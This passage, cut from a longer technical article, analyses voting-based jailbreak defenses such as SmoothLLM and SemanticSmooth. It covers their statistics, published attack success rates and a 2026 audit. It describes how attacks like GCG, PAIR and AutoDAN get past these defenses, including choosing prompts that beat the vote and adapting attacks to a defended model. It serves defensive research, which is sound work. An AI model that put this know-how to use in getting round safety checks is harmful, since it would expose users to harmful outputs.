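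LLMFilter also draws on the model's own training, by asking the model to assess a finished answer. Voting does use that training, but this gives it an advantage mainly over filters that need a separately trained judge.

An operator can also use both. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025), which proposes a different smoothing defense, recommends combining such methods in a layered system with a second model that detects attacks or intercepts harmful outputs. If the two layers fail independently, a filter that misses 20% of harmful answers would stop 80% of those that get past the vote. But an answer that one judge mislabels may also be hard for the other to classify, and the filter would then stop a smaller share.

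### Returning an answer to the original prompt

SmoothLLM loses accuracy partly because it answers damaged prompts. One remedy is to use the damaged copies only for the vote and return the model's answer to the original prompt. Two defenses do this in different ways, and it matters a great deal which vote outcome leads to that answer.

TiltedSmoothLLM, a variant by Robey and colleagues, uses the threshold γ = (N − 1)/N, so it declares a jailbreak only if the vote is unanimous. According to the June 2024 text, when the vote V is 0, the defense returns LLM(P), the response to the unaltered prompt.

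As printed, this rule would give no protection. When an attack works on the unaltered prompt, one copy labeled 0 is enough to make V equal 0, and the attacker then receives the jailbroken response to that prompt. If all the labels are 1, the usual rule returns one of the copies' responses, which is also jailbroken. The variant's ASR therefore could not be lower than an undefended model's, apart from randomness in the model's wording. Lowering γ would not help, because a fragile attack produces a safe vote at any reasonable threshold. Under this rule, a DSP of 0.993 would mean a 99.3% chance of returning the jailbroken response.

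The reported ASRs contradict the printed rule. Robey and colleagues measured them with N = 10 and q = 5%.

| Attack and model | Undefended | SmoothLLM | TiltedSmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Vicuna | 82% | 47% | 43% |
| PAIR, GPT-3.5 | 76% | 12% | 10% |
| GCG, Vicuna | 58% | 1% | 0% |
| GCG, GPT-3.5 | 34% | 1% | 2% |

Most likely, the text has the condition backwards and the defense returns LLM(P) when V is 1. An attacker would then receive the model's answer to the original prompt only if the attack succeeded on all ten copies, which fits the low ASRs.

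The other reported result is harder to explain this way. Robey and colleagues write that the variant matched the undefended model's accuracy on InstructionFollow at every q. With the condition reversed and a judge that looks for refusals, an honest user would get the original answer only if the judge found no refusal in any of the ten responses. Even if each copy had only a 1% chance of being refused, nearly 10% of honest users would not get that answer. The printed rule, combined with a judge of harm, would explain the accuracy, since nearly every harmless prompt would get V = 0 and an undamaged answer, but that rule cannot produce the reported ASRs.

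The code that Robey and colleagues released does not settle the matter, because it includes only the ordinary defense, with a threshold of 1/2 and a response taken from one of the copies. A separate implementation in the PandaGuard library, *Source code for panda_guard.role.defenses.smoothllm*, follows the same rule. Anyone who builds the tilted variant from the printed description should therefore reverse the condition and use a judge that detects refusals.

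Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing correctly answers the original question only after a vote to accept. Lin and colleagues write this answer as LLM(G), where G is the goal without the attacker's suffix. The defense cannot locate the start of a suffix, so in practice it would have to answer the whole prompt P.

Their DSP concerns only the vote, so the guarantee does not cover the answer to the original prompt. Every run that reaches this answer counts as a failure. This is cautious as long as the DSP is high, but it makes the judge's false alarms more dangerous than they are in SmoothLLM.

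Suppose the perturbations mostly break an attack, so that 10% of the copies get harmful answers, 30% get refusals and 60% get confused replies. A phrase search labels both the harmful and the confused replies 1. With ten copies, the vote is then "accept" in 85% of runs. In those runs, SmoothLLM would return a random response labeled 1. Only one in seven of these is harmful, so the attacker would get a harmful answer about 12% of the time. A defense that answers the original prompt after an "accept" vote would give the attacker the full jailbroken answer 85% of the time.

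The repair step makes confused replies less common because it gives the model readable prompts. A judge that labels confused replies 0 would reduce the danger further. The operator could also have a judge check the answer to the original prompt before releasing it, but that judge would have to recognize harm rather than detect refusals, since a jailbroken answer contains no refusal.

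## Independence between copies and differences between prompts

The binomial formula requires the N votes on a prompt to be independent. For a single fixed prompt they are, because the defense draws each perturbation separately. This holds even though one model reads N versions of the same text and, in SmoothLLM, those versions share most of their characters. The formula gives the wrong result when someone applies it to the average α of many different prompts.

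### Votes on a single prompt

Suppose each copy of a prompt has a 0.8 probability (α) of getting a safe vote. If the first copy gets a jailbreak vote, the second still has a 0.8 chance of a safe vote, because its positions and characters are drawn independently of the first copy's. Repeated flips of one biased coin are independent in the same way. The similarity between copies affects the value of α. An attack that survives typing errors will work in most copies, so its α is low.

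Robey and colleagues define SmoothLLM so that the copies are independent draws from one distribution of perturbed prompts. In their proof, α is a function of both the prompt and q. If the model samples its wording, the votes stay independent as long as it samples each response separately.

An observer who doesn't know α can learn about it from the early votes. After nine jailbreak votes, α is probably low, so the observer should expect a tenth. The votes are conditionally independent, meaning that they are independent given the prompt, but not for someone who is unsure what kind of prompt it is.

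Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume "relatively independent perturbation effects", an assumption they say may fail for some attacks. It is about the characters within one copy, because they explain the exponential decay by giving each changed character its own chance of breaking the attack. If the assumption fails, α changes, but the votes of different copies remain independent.

### Implementations that break the independence

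A programming error can remove the independence. If the program resets its random seed before every copy, all N copies are identical. The vote is then unanimous, provided the model's responses do not vary, and the DSP equals α. If the program produces five different copies and uses each one twice, the ten votes count as only five independent votes. At α = 0.8, this lowers the DSP from 0.994 to 0.942.

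Drawing rewrites without replacement also changes the result. A defense with seven copies could use each of SemanticSmooth's seven rewrites exactly once. If five of the rewrites always break an attack and the other two never do, this defense gets five safe votes every time, so its DSP is 1. Choosing a rewrite at random for each copy instead gives an α of 5/7 and a DSP of 0.89. But if only three of the rewrites break the attack, using each one once gives a DSP of 0, compared with 0.35 for random choice.

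This fits a theorem that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1956 about independent voters of unequal reliability. *More, better or different?* (2024), a study of jury theorems, illustrates it with three jurors who are right 70% of the time on average. The best such jury has two members who are always right and one who is right 10% of the time, so its majority is always right. If each juror is right 70% of the time, the majority is right only 78% of the time. Differences between the copies of one prompt can therefore help the defense, as long as the average copy is reliable enough.

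A defense might also choose later copies based on earlier votes. Stopping a ten-copy vote after five safe votes doesn't change the outcome, which is already certain. But the binomial formula for ten copies no longer applies if the defense stops as soon as either side leads by two votes. The DSP is then α²/(α² + (1 − α)²), or 0.941 at α = 0.8.

### Averages over different prompts

Suppose 90% of the attack prompts in a set have α = 1 and the other 10% have α = 0. The average α is 0.9, for which the binomial formula with ten copies gives a DSP of 0.99985, or an ASR of 0.015%. But the defense stops every prompt in the larger group and none in the smaller one, so the actual ASR is 10%.

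Averaging α across prompts before applying the formula is a mistake. The correct order is to calculate a DSP for each prompt and then average the results. The theorem covers one prompt at a time, which is easy to overlook because Lin and colleagues write α(q), without the prompt.

With less extreme mixtures, extra copies can make the defense worse on average. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) found this effect in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, where GPT-3.5 answered multiple-choice questions by majority vote. More calls improved results on easy questions and worsened them on hard ones, so overall accuracy could rise at first and then fall. The same happens to the defense if half of the attack prompts have α = 0.8 and half have α = 0.4. It stops 60% of them with one copy, 63% with five and 59% with 21, and the share approaches 50% as N grows.

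Chen, Davis and colleagues also state a theorem about mixtures of two types of question. The conditions as printed would mean that accuracy in this example always rises with more calls, so they appear to be swapped. Their formula for the best number of calls gives the right answer here, about 5.4.

### The beta-binomial model

Real prompts are unlikely to fall into two neat groups. The beta-binomial model instead lets α vary continuously from prompt to prompt. It draws an α for each prompt from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and then draws N independent votes with that α. If the two parameters of the beta distribution are x and y, the average α is x/(x + y), and the correlation between two votes on a randomly chosen prompt is

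ρ = 1/(x + y + 1).

When every prompt has the same α, ρ is 0. When every prompt's α is either 0 or 1, ρ is 1, because all votes on the same prompt then agree.

Correlation makes the share of safe votes vary more from prompt to prompt. The effective number of votes expresses this as the number of uncorrelated votes that would produce the same variation:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

With N = 10 and ρ = 0.2, this is 10/2.8, or about 3.6. Twenty copies raise it only to about 4.2, and no number of copies can raise it above 1/ρ = 5.

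The table shows what this does to the ASR when the average α is 0.9.

| ρ | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 10 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% | 0.015% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 10% | 2.8% | 2.6% | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 5.5% | 7.2% | 7.7% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

At ρ = 0.2, the second copy provides nearly all the benefit. At ρ = 0.5, ten copies do worse than two, because a two-copy vote blocks every tie and ties become rarer as N grows. The effective number is only a rough guide to these results. Five independent votes with α = 0.9 would give an ASR of 0.9%, but the correlated vote at ρ = 0.2 never gets below 2.3%. That floor is the share of prompts with α below one half.

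### How much prompts differ in practice

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, fitted a beta-binomial model to jailbreak attempts on undefended models. They made 10,000 attempts at each of 159 harmful requests, for twelve combinations of attack, model and judge. Their fitted parameters imply values of ρ between 0.06 and 0.63. These values show that success rates can differ greatly between requests, but they are not values for a voting defense, because each attempt also drew a new attack prompt.

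In the combination with the highest ρ, an attempt succeeded about 27% of the time on average, but 1,000 attempts at each request broke only 75% of the requests. If every request had the average success rate, 20 attempts each would have broken 99.8%. The beta model passed a statistical test in nine of the twelve combinations. Feng and colleagues attribute the other three partly to an excess of requests that nearly always or nearly never succeed.

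*Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) also found large differences between prompts, after allowing for the model, the attack strategy and other factors. A prompt one standard deviation above the average had nearly seven times the average odds of success.

Differences between prompts make extra copies less useful to the defender, and they also make resubmission less useful to the attacker. If 1% of prompts always succeed and the rest never do, the average DSP is 0.99, and an attacker who submits a randomly chosen prompt 100 times has a 1% chance of succeeding at least once. If every prompt had a DSP of 0.99, that chance would be 63%.

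### Condorcet's theorem with correlated votes

Jury theorists studied correlated votes before language models existed. Jurors who hear the same misleading witness or influence one another tend to err together. *More, better or different?* reports that Krishna Ladha proved a version of Condorcet's theorem for dependent votes in 1992. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) explains that such versions require competent voters and a limit on their average correlation, because highly correlated voters mostly vote the same way and adding more of them achieves little.

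Ladha's next paper, which *Aggregation of Antagonistic Contingent Preferences* (2024) cites, connects the jury theorem to a theorem of Bruno de Finetti. De Finetti proved that any infinite sequence of yes-or-no outcomes whose order doesn't affect their probability is equivalent to drawing a probability at random and then repeatedly flipping a coin that lands heads with that probability. For a voting defense, choosing a prompt is the random draw, and α is the coin's probability of heads. As N grows, the success rate approaches the share of prompts with α above one half, plus half the share with α exactly one half.

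In another common model, the jury has an opinion leader whom each voter may follow. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) translates the leader's influence into covariance and correlation, so results from one model carry over to the other. Suppose the leader and the voters are each right 90% of the time, and each voter copies the leader with probability 0.45 and otherwise votes independently. The correlation between two voters is then 0.45², or about 0.2.

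In a voting defense, the leader corresponds to some property of the prompt that affects all of its copies. With these numbers, 90% of prompts have an α of 0.945 and 10% have an α of 0.495. The average α, the correlation and the two-copy ASR of 2.8% all match the ρ = 0.2 row of the table. But with ten copies the ASR is 3.9% instead of 2.6%, and with unlimited copies it rises to 10% instead of falling to 2.3%. An operator who knows only the average α and the correlation therefore cannot predict the ASR of a vote over many copies.

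Correlation has its largest effect on unanimous errors. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates panels of 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If the advisers are independent, all 14 are wrong about once in 20 million questions. If the hidden variables that determine their answers have a correlation of 0.2, the rate rises to about once in 2,000, and at 0.5 to about once in 67. A unanimous vote in a voting defense can likewise be wrong if the copies share a cause of error, such as a kind of response that the judge misclassifies.

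### Two meanings of ε

The (k, ε) certificate depends on distinguishing independence between copies from differences between prompts. In the case study by Kumarappan and Mehrotra, k is 6 and ε is 0.05, which gives a lower bound on α of 0.929.

Suppose every suffix has an independent 5% chance of surviving each copy in which six or more of its characters change. The bound then holds for every suffix, and with ten copies the ASR is at most about 0.002%. Suppose instead that 5% of suffixes survive any number of changes, while the others always fail once six characters change. The average survival rate is still 5%, but the suffixes that always survive have an α of 0, so the ASR cannot fall below 5% however many copies the defense uses.

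The problem is that the case study chooses ε by treating an ASR averaged over 500 prompts as a property of each suffix. The theorem itself does not have this problem, because its definition applies to one suffix at a time. A suffix that always survives is not (6, 0.05)-unstable, so the certificate does not cover it.

The exponential curve that Kumarappan and Mehrotra fitted is consistent with both descriptions. It would arise if each change had the same chance of breaking any suffix, or if each suffix broke at its own fixed number of changes and those numbers were spread over the suffixes in the right proportions. In the second case, the roughly 6% of working suffixes that survive ten changes would succeed on more than half of their copies, because copies in the case study have ten changes to the suffix on average. With many copies, the ASR would settle near 6%, and the organization would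 miss its target of a 95% DSP. If all working suffixes were alike, ten copies would be far more than enough to meet that target.

Repeated measurements of the same prompts can show how much the chance of a jailbreak differs between prompts. A ten-copy run already produces ten labels per prompt, so researchers only need to publish how many prompts got zero jailbreak votes, one, two and so on. The attack success rates (ASRs) for one and two copies are enough to calculate ρ, the correlation between the labels of two copies of the same prompt. Suppose the ASR is 10% with one copy and 2.8% with two, where both copies must be jailbroken. If every prompt had the same 10% chance per copy, the two-copy ASR would be 1%. The excess is 1.8 percentage points, and dividing it by 0.9 × 0.1 gives ρ = 0.2.

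*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) also recommends publishing records of individual attempts, after finding that repeating unchanged requests raises the measured success rate. Pratap and colleagues' tests of SemanticSmooth give a partial answer for semantic attacks. The votes on a prompt tended to be either all safe or all jailbroken, which suggests that ρ is close to 1.

### Two copies against ten in published results

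Lin and colleagues published ASRs for GCG attacks against their Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing at q = 5%, with two copies and with ten. If all prompts had the same α, the two-copy ASR would be enough to calculate α and predict the ten-copy ASR.

| Perturbation | Measured, N = 2 | Measured, N = 10 | Predicted for N = 10 from a shared α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.015% |
| Character insertion | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.008% |
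| Character swap | 0.5% | 0% | 0.002% |
| Word deletion | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.008% |
| Word substitution | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.002% |
| Word insertion | 0.5% | 0% | 0.002% |

For patches, the measured ASR with ten copies is more than 50 times the prediction. A few prompts that get through nearly every time would explain this gap, whether the attack survives the perturbations or the judge keeps mislabeling the responses. The tie rule cannot explain it, because the prediction already includes that rule.

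However, these results depend on only a handful of prompts. Lin and colleagues do not say how many they tested, but the percentages fit one to four successes among about 390 prompts. For patches, that would be four successes with two copies and three with ten. For character insertion, it would be three with two copies and one with ten, and a single success is weak evidence. Across all six perturbations, there would be seven successes with ten copies, compared with about 0.14 expected under shared values of α. The six tests probably used the same prompts, so they are not six independent confirmations. The results still make a single shared α unlikely, but there are too few successes to estimate ρ.

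The published figures for SmoothLLM cannot show how much α varies between prompts, because two of them may conflict under the printed tie rule. GCG's ASR on Vicuna, measured with two copies and swaps at q = 10%, is 13.9%. Under that rule, the ASR with ten copies would be 12.4% if all prompts shared one α, and at least about 9% for any mixture of prompts. But Robey and colleagues report that with swaps and more than six copies the ASR falls below 1%. If that statement covers q = 10%, the two results cannot both follow from the rule. They would be compatible if the two-copy experiment had settled ties at random, because the ASR would then be 13.9% with a single copy and about 0.4% with ten.

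### Prompts chosen by the attacker

An average over past attacks describes the next one only if the next prompt comes from the same population. Feng and colleagues note that their fitted parameters are specific to one set of requests and may change with another. An attacker has every reason to depart from the average by choosing prompts with a low α, since those are the ones that beat the vote.

In the population with an average α of 0.9 and ρ = 0.2, a randomly chosen prompt beats a ten-copy vote 2.6% of the time. But an attacker who collects 100 prompts from this population has about a 90% chance of having at least one with an α below one half. If the underlying model is open, the attacker can run the same defense privately, test each prompt many times and submit only the best. Keeping the random seeds secret does not prevent this, because α depends on the prompt and the settings, not on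 any particular random draw.

Adding copies can help this attacker, since a larger vote stops a prompt with α = 0.4 less often. It also lowers the ASR of most ordinary attacks, so the ASR on a fixed set of old prompts could fall while the defense gets weaker against the prompts an attacker would select.

A developer can bound the share of prompts in a known population that have an α below one half. If a random sample of 500 prompts contains none, that share is at most 0.6% with 95% confidence. This assumes the developer has measured each α precisely, which takes far more than ten copies per prompt. The bound also does not cover prompts that someone writes or selects to beat the defense, because they are not random draws from the population.

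## What experiments with voting defenses measured

The binomial formula gives the defense success probability (DSP) for a single prompt. Experiments measure the attack success rate (ASR) over a set of prompts, so each figure depends on the prompts, the model, the judge and the defense. Most published figures come from models released in 2022 and 2023. On those models, SmoothLLM stopped nearly all GCG attacks and roughly half of PAIR attacks. A 2026 audit of newer models found almost no benefit against semantic attacks.

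### SmoothLLM on JBB-Behaviors

JBB-Behaviors is the set of harmful requests in *JailbreakBench* (2024), a public benchmark that also supplies attack prompts, so different groups can test defenses on the same ones. Robey and colleagues ran SmoothLLM on it with ten copies and q = 5%. They compared it with a perplexity filter, which rejects any prompt to which a language model assigns too low a probability.

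| Attack | Model | Undefended | Perplexity filter | SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Vicuna | 58% | 1% | 1% |
| GCG | GPT-3.5 | 34% | 1% | 1% |
| PAIR | Vicuna | 82% | 81% | 47% |
| PAIR | GPT-3.5 | 76% | 15% | 12% |
| PAIR | GPT-4 | 50% | 43% | 25% |

SmoothLLM and the filter both stop almost all GCG attacks, but SmoothLLM has to generate ten responses to do it. SmoothLLM's advantage is against PAIR attacks on Vicuna and GPT-4, where the filter has little effect, though about half of those attacks still succeed against SmoothLLM.

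Robey and colleagues also write that SmoothLLM cuts PAIR's ASR on GPT-3.5 by a factor of 29, but the table gives a factor of about six. The larger figure comes from a chart that plots the best of 30 combinations of N and q. Choosing the settings on the same prompts used to measure the result overstates the defense's effect, because an operator has to fix N and q before the attacks arrive.

Undefended ASRs also go out of date quickly. The paper that introduced GCG reported that suffixes found on Vicuna worked on GPT-4 34.5% of the time. About two months later, Robey and colleagues measured 5.6%, a drop they attribute to patches by OpenAI. A defended ASR therefore means little without an undefended ASR from the same experiment.

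### The same defense tested by other groups

Three other groups have run SmoothLLM on Vicuna. The table gives the ASR without the defense and then with it.

| Source | GCG | PAIR |
|---|---|---|
| Robey and colleagues | 58% → 1% | 82% → 47% |
| Ji and colleagues | 100% → 0% | 100% → 46% |
| *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* | 94% → 7% | 84% → 66% |
| Lin and colleagues | 95% → 9% | 98% → 52% |

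All four found that SmoothLLM works far better against GCG than against PAIR, but their results against PAIR differ. In *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models*, SmoothLLM altered 10% of each prompt, twice as much as in the JBB-Behaviors test, yet it stopped fewer attacks.

The judge used for the votes may explain this. Robey and colleagues used Llama Guard for PAIR, but their public code, which the other group used, comes with a phrase search. *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the two judges and found that SmoothLLM performs better with Llama Guard. This takes a lot more compute, because a second model has to read the responses.

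Results also differ for RandomSearch, an automated attack. Robey and colleagues write that SmoothLLM reduces its success rate to near zero. *JailbreakBench* measured 0% on Llama 2 but 68% on Vicuna, down from 89% without a defense. Robey and colleagues' figure again comes from the best of their 30 settings, which may account for part of the gap.

### Rewriting and repairing the copies

SemanticSmooth does better than SmoothLLM against PAIR when a trained network chooses the rewrites. On Vicuna, Ji and colleagues measured an ASR of 20% for SemanticSmooth and 46% for SmoothLLM. On GPT-3.5, the rates were 28% and 60%. With randomly chosen rewrites, SemanticSmooth's ASR on Vicuna was 44%, so most of its improvement over SmoothLLM there came from the network.

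That network was trained on other GCG and PAIR prompts, which could have given it an advantage against these two attacks. But it also lowered the ASR of AutoDAN, which was not in its training data, to 26% on Vicuna, compared with 56% for SmoothLLM.

In May 2026, Lin and colleagues compared both defenses with their own, Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing. They used GPT-3.5 and the 7-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. The attacks were GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo, a newer attack that uses fluent language. They do not say which judge produced the results.

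| Defense | GCG, Vicuna | PAIR, Vicuna | AutoDAN-Turbo, Vicuna | GCG, Qwen2.5 | PAIR, GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 98% | 80% | 19.4% | 56% |
| SmoothLLM | 8.6% | 52% | 52% | 12.0% | 34% |
| SemanticSmooth, random rewrites | 7.4% | 42% | 56% | 7.4% | 28% |
| SemanticSmooth, trained network | 2.2% | 22% | 44% | 2.4% | 24% |
| Disrupt-and-Rectify, random rewrites | 3.4% | 36% | 51% | 3.1% | 22% |
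| Disrupt-and-Rectify, trained network | 0% | 20% | 38% | 1.0% | 12% |

The new method has the lowest ASR in every column, but its lead over SemanticSmooth against PAIR is uncertain. All the PAIR percentages are even numbers, which fits a test of 50 prompts. If so, the difference between 22% and 20% on Vicuna is a single prompt. Over all four models, the new method would have let through 22 of 200 attacks and SemanticSmooth 32. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in seven. On Vicuna, both methods improve on SmoothLLM by more than chance could plausibly explain.

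The fragility of GCG suffixes also varies by model. SmoothLLM reduces the ASR on Vicuna to about a tenth of its undefended value, but on Qwen2.5 it only reduces it from 19.4% to 12.0%. An operator who assumed that GCG suffixes were as fragile on Qwen2.5 as on Vicuna would greatly overestimate the protection.

Lin and colleagues then ran PAIR directly against each defended model, which makes the attack adaptive. On Vicuna, the ASR was 60% for SmoothLLM, 28% for SemanticSmooth with the trained network and 22% for the new method. These rates were two to eight percentage points higher than with the ready-made prompts. Robey and colleagues similarly found that an adaptive version of GCG was no stronger against SmoothLLM than the ordinary version.

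Ji and colleagues found a larger effect for SemanticSmooth. When PAIR targeted the defended Vicuna, its ASR rose from 20% to 34%, even though the undefended rate in that experiment was 76% instead of 100%. All of these tests adapted an existing attack, so a stronger adaptive attack could do better.

### The cost in accuracy and computation

Lin and colleagues used the 541 instructions in InstructionFollow to measure the effect on honest users. The last two columns are for the versions with a trained network.

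| Model | Undefended | SmoothLLM | SemanticSmooth | Disrupt-and-Rectify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 38.1% | 19.8% | 35.4% | 36.7% |
| Llama 2 | 36.6% | 17.0% | 30.9% | 33.6% |
| Qwen2.5 | 61.6% | 31.3% | 56.2% | 58.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63.2% | 44.0% | 58.7% | 61.2% |

SmoothLLM roughly halves the accuracy of the three open models. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* reports a similar fall on Vicuna, from 47% to 24%, and found that a grading model preferred Vicuna's answers to reference answers 27.8% of the time, down from 61.5%.

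Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing should lose little accuracy, because it answers the original question after a vote to accept. If refusals caused all of the loss, the result for Vicuna would mean that it refuses about 4% of harmless instructions. With random rewrites, however, its accuracy on Vicuna is only 30.5%, which would mean it refuses about 20% of them. Either the random version refuses that often, or some of the scored answers came from rewritten copies of the question.

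With ten copies and swaps at q = 5%, SmoothLLM lowers Llama 2's accuracy on OpenBookQA from 33.8% to 23.2%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. On ToxiGen, a two-way classification task, the undefended model scores only 51.6%, so it has almost no lead over guessing to lose. Robey and colleagues describe the losses on both benchmarks as small. On PIQA, where each question has two options, the score falls from 76.7% to 62.1%, which removes more than half of the model's lead over guessing.

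SemanticSmooth and Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing use the model to rewrite and then answer each of the N copies of a prompt, so ten copies take about twenty model calls, not counting the judge.

Running the copies in parallel shortens the user's wait but doesn't reduce the amount of computation. For Vicuna on an A100 processor, Robey and colleagues measured about 3.5 seconds with two copies and 4.2 with ten. Lin and colleagues measured 0.7 seconds with one copy, 1.6 with two and 7.7 with ten. Ten copies took eleven times as long as one in their test, although they conclude that their method has no significant computational overhead.

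Two broader benchmarks also identify high token use as a weakness. *PandaGuard* (2025) found that SmoothLLM used up to five times as many tokens as an undefended model. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) compared accuracy, mistaken refusals and token use, and found that defenses with several rounds of model calls, such as SmoothLLM, used the most tokens. It adds that developers often deploy defenses with little knowledge of such side effects.

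Robey and colleagues argue that the attacker bears most of the computational burden, because GCG takes about 256,000 queries to produce one suffix and SmoothLLM needs at most about 20 to answer a prompt. But the operator must also run the extra queries for every honest prompt. With ten copies, the nine extra calls per prompt add up to 256,000 after about 28,000 prompts, and the attacker can reuse a suffix that works.

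### The 2026 audit of newer models

In August 2026, Pratap and colleagues published an audit of six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. They ran each model on a local workstation and tested it with 100 single-turn semantic jailbreak prompts. The prompts came from more than 40 public sources, including forums, code repositories and research papers, and the auditors added some of their own. Llama Guard 3 labelled the responses, and three people checked a subset of the labels.

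Before looking at the results, Pratap and colleagues wrote down what they expected if each defense's assumptions failed. They predicted that SmoothLLM's ASR would be at or above the undefended rate, because changing a few characters leaves the meaning of a role-play scenario intact. They predicted the same for SemanticSmooth, because a rewrite that preserves a prompt's meaning also preserves a semantic attack.

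SmoothLLM used ten copies with swaps at q = 10%, and SemanticSmooth used seven copies. The audit also covered Self-Denoised Smoothing, a voting defense that hides 30% of the tokens in each of seven copies and has the model fill the gaps.

| Model | Undefended | SmoothLLM | SemanticSmooth | Self-Denoised Smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 4% | 1.5% | 0% |
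| Phi-4 | 24% | 38% | 32% | 36% |
| Granite 4.1 | 56% | 49% | 62.5% | 28% |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean | 13.33% | 15.17% | 16.00% | 10.66% |

In the audit, SmoothLLM let through 91 attacks out of 600, compared with 80 for the undefended models. Chance would produce a difference at least this large about a third of the time, so the averages do not show that SmoothLLM makes models less safe overall. The 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of about two percentage points to a rise of about six, which rules out a large benefit on these prompts, such as the halving of PAIR's ASR on older models.

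Without a defense, four of the six models refused every prompt. Their ASR could not fall, so the prediction that ASR would stay the same or rise could fail only on Phi-4 and Granite 4.1. Granite's ASR fell by seven points under SmoothLLM, but this could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.32).

Self-Denoised Smoothing cut Granite's ASR from 56% to 28%, the largest change any of the voting defenses produced. The drop remains significant after correction for the audit's 30 comparisons. Pratap and colleagues nevertheless describe Phi-4's 14-point rise under SmoothLLM as the study's largest single-turn effect. They attribute Granite's improvement to the masking, which sometimes removes enough of the role-play to make the model refuse.

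### What α means in the audit

Pratap and colleagues base their prediction for SmoothLLM on the claim that α goes to zero for semantic attacks. If α were zero in the binomial formula, every copy would be labeled a jailbreak and the ASR would be 100%. But Gemma 4 had an ASR of 0% under SmoothLLM, so its copies must usually have been labeled safe.

The value that goes to zero is the one that Robey and colleagues calculate from k. Their calculation counts a copy as safe only if the random changes have broken the attack, so it excludes copies that the model would have refused anyway. Their definition of k-unstable also requires the unaltered prompt to jailbreak the model, so the calculation does not apply to any of the 100 prompts on Gemma.

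The outcome of the vote depends on the model's actual refusal rate on the altered copies. If the noise hardly changes that rate, the vote will match the model's usual response to the original prompt. This gives much the same prediction without setting α to zero.

### Why Phi-4 may have become less safe

With SmoothLLM, the number of successful attacks on Phi-4 rose from 24 to 38 out of 100. Pratap and colleagues hypothesize that random characters disturb the surface wording on which the model learned to refuse but leave the harmful request understandable, so a borderline model might comply where a strongly trained one would still refuse. They predict that a larger q would widen the gap on borderline models, but they ran SmoothLLM only at q = 10%. Granite also seems borderline, since it complied with about half of the prompts without a defense, yet its ASR did not rise with SmoothLLM.

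The vote itself could account for part of the increase. If the model's wording varies between runs, an attack that works in 75% of single responses wins a ten-copy vote 92% of the time. Attacks that work less than about 58% of the time succeed less often under the vote than on a single response. If attacks succeed on 24% of single responses on average, voting can raise the expected ASR to about 30% at most, a rise less than half as large as the one observed.

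Chance could also explain the difference. Pratap and colleagues did not adjust the p-value of about 0.03 for the other comparisons in the audit. Their test also treats the two sets of results as independent, although both come from the same 100 prompts. A paired test would use the number of prompts that changed outcome in each direction. Its p-value could range from about 0.0001, if 14 attacks started to succeed and none stopped, to about 0.1, if all 24 original successes failed and 38 other attacks succeeded.

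The rise on Phi-4 is therefore a reason to test a defense on the model it will protect, but random characters have not yet been shown to cause it. *PandaGuard* found that all the defenses it tested lowered the ASR, and that smaller open models benefited most. It used different attacks and models, so both results can be correct.

### Attacks outside the test set

The audit's attackers did not know which defense they faced, and their prompts were already public. Developers may have trained newer models to refuse some of these prompts, which could help explain why four models refused every prompt. An attacker who writes new prompts for a particular model and defense could succeed more often.

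If the 100 prompts were a random sample from some population, zero successes would put the ASR for that population below 3% with 95% confidence. This limit would not apply to a different kind of attack. In the same audit, undefended DeepSeek-R1 refused all 100 single-turn prompts, but attacks spread over four turns of conversation succeeded 75.7% of the time. These multi-turn attacks succeeded 5.0% to 34.9% of the time against the other three models that had refused every single-turn prompt. The multi-turn tests used a conversation monitor but none of the voting defenses.

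The older results also show that testing a defense against one attack may not reveal its weakness to another. On Vicuna, with the same settings, SmoothLLM let through 1% of GCG attacks and 47% of PAIR attacks.

An attacker can choose the attack that works best, so an average over attacks can understate the risk. Against Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing on Vicuna, the most successful of the three attacks tested was AutoDAN-Turbo, with an ASR of 38%, while GCG had an ASR of 0%. An attacker who tried all three on each request would succeed at least as often as with AutoDAN-Turbo alone. Adding a fourth attack could raise the success rate further, and testing any number of attacks does not set an upper limit on how often an untested one would succeed.

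## Certificates that hold against every attack within a limit

A worst-case certificate covers even attacks that nobody has written yet, as long as they stay within a stated distance of a known prompt.

The formula for SmoothLLM's DSP gives the chance that the vote stops a particular attack prompt, provided that the prompt's suffix is k-unstable. A worst-case certificate starts from a harmful prompt that the defense already catches. The developer measures how reliably the defense catches it and uses the result to derive a distance d. The defense then also catches every prompt that differs from the original in at most d places. The proof doesn't depend on how the attacker chose the changes or how fragile the attack is. However, d is usually small, and the certificate doesn't cover prompts that differ from every tested prompt in more than d places.

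### Why averaging over noise limits an attacker

Cohen and colleagues prove such a certificate for randomized smoothing of images with Gaussian noise, which shifts each pixel by a random amount.

Altering a few pixels can abruptly change an ordinary classifier's answer, but the share of a picture's noisy copies that receive a given label changes only gradually. If the alteration is small compared with the noise, the original and altered pictures produce almost the same distribution of noisy copies. The classifier labels a given copy the same way whichever picture it came from, so the share with each label cannot differ much between the two pictures.

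If there are two labels and the classifier gives the right one to a share p of the noisy copies, the certified radius is

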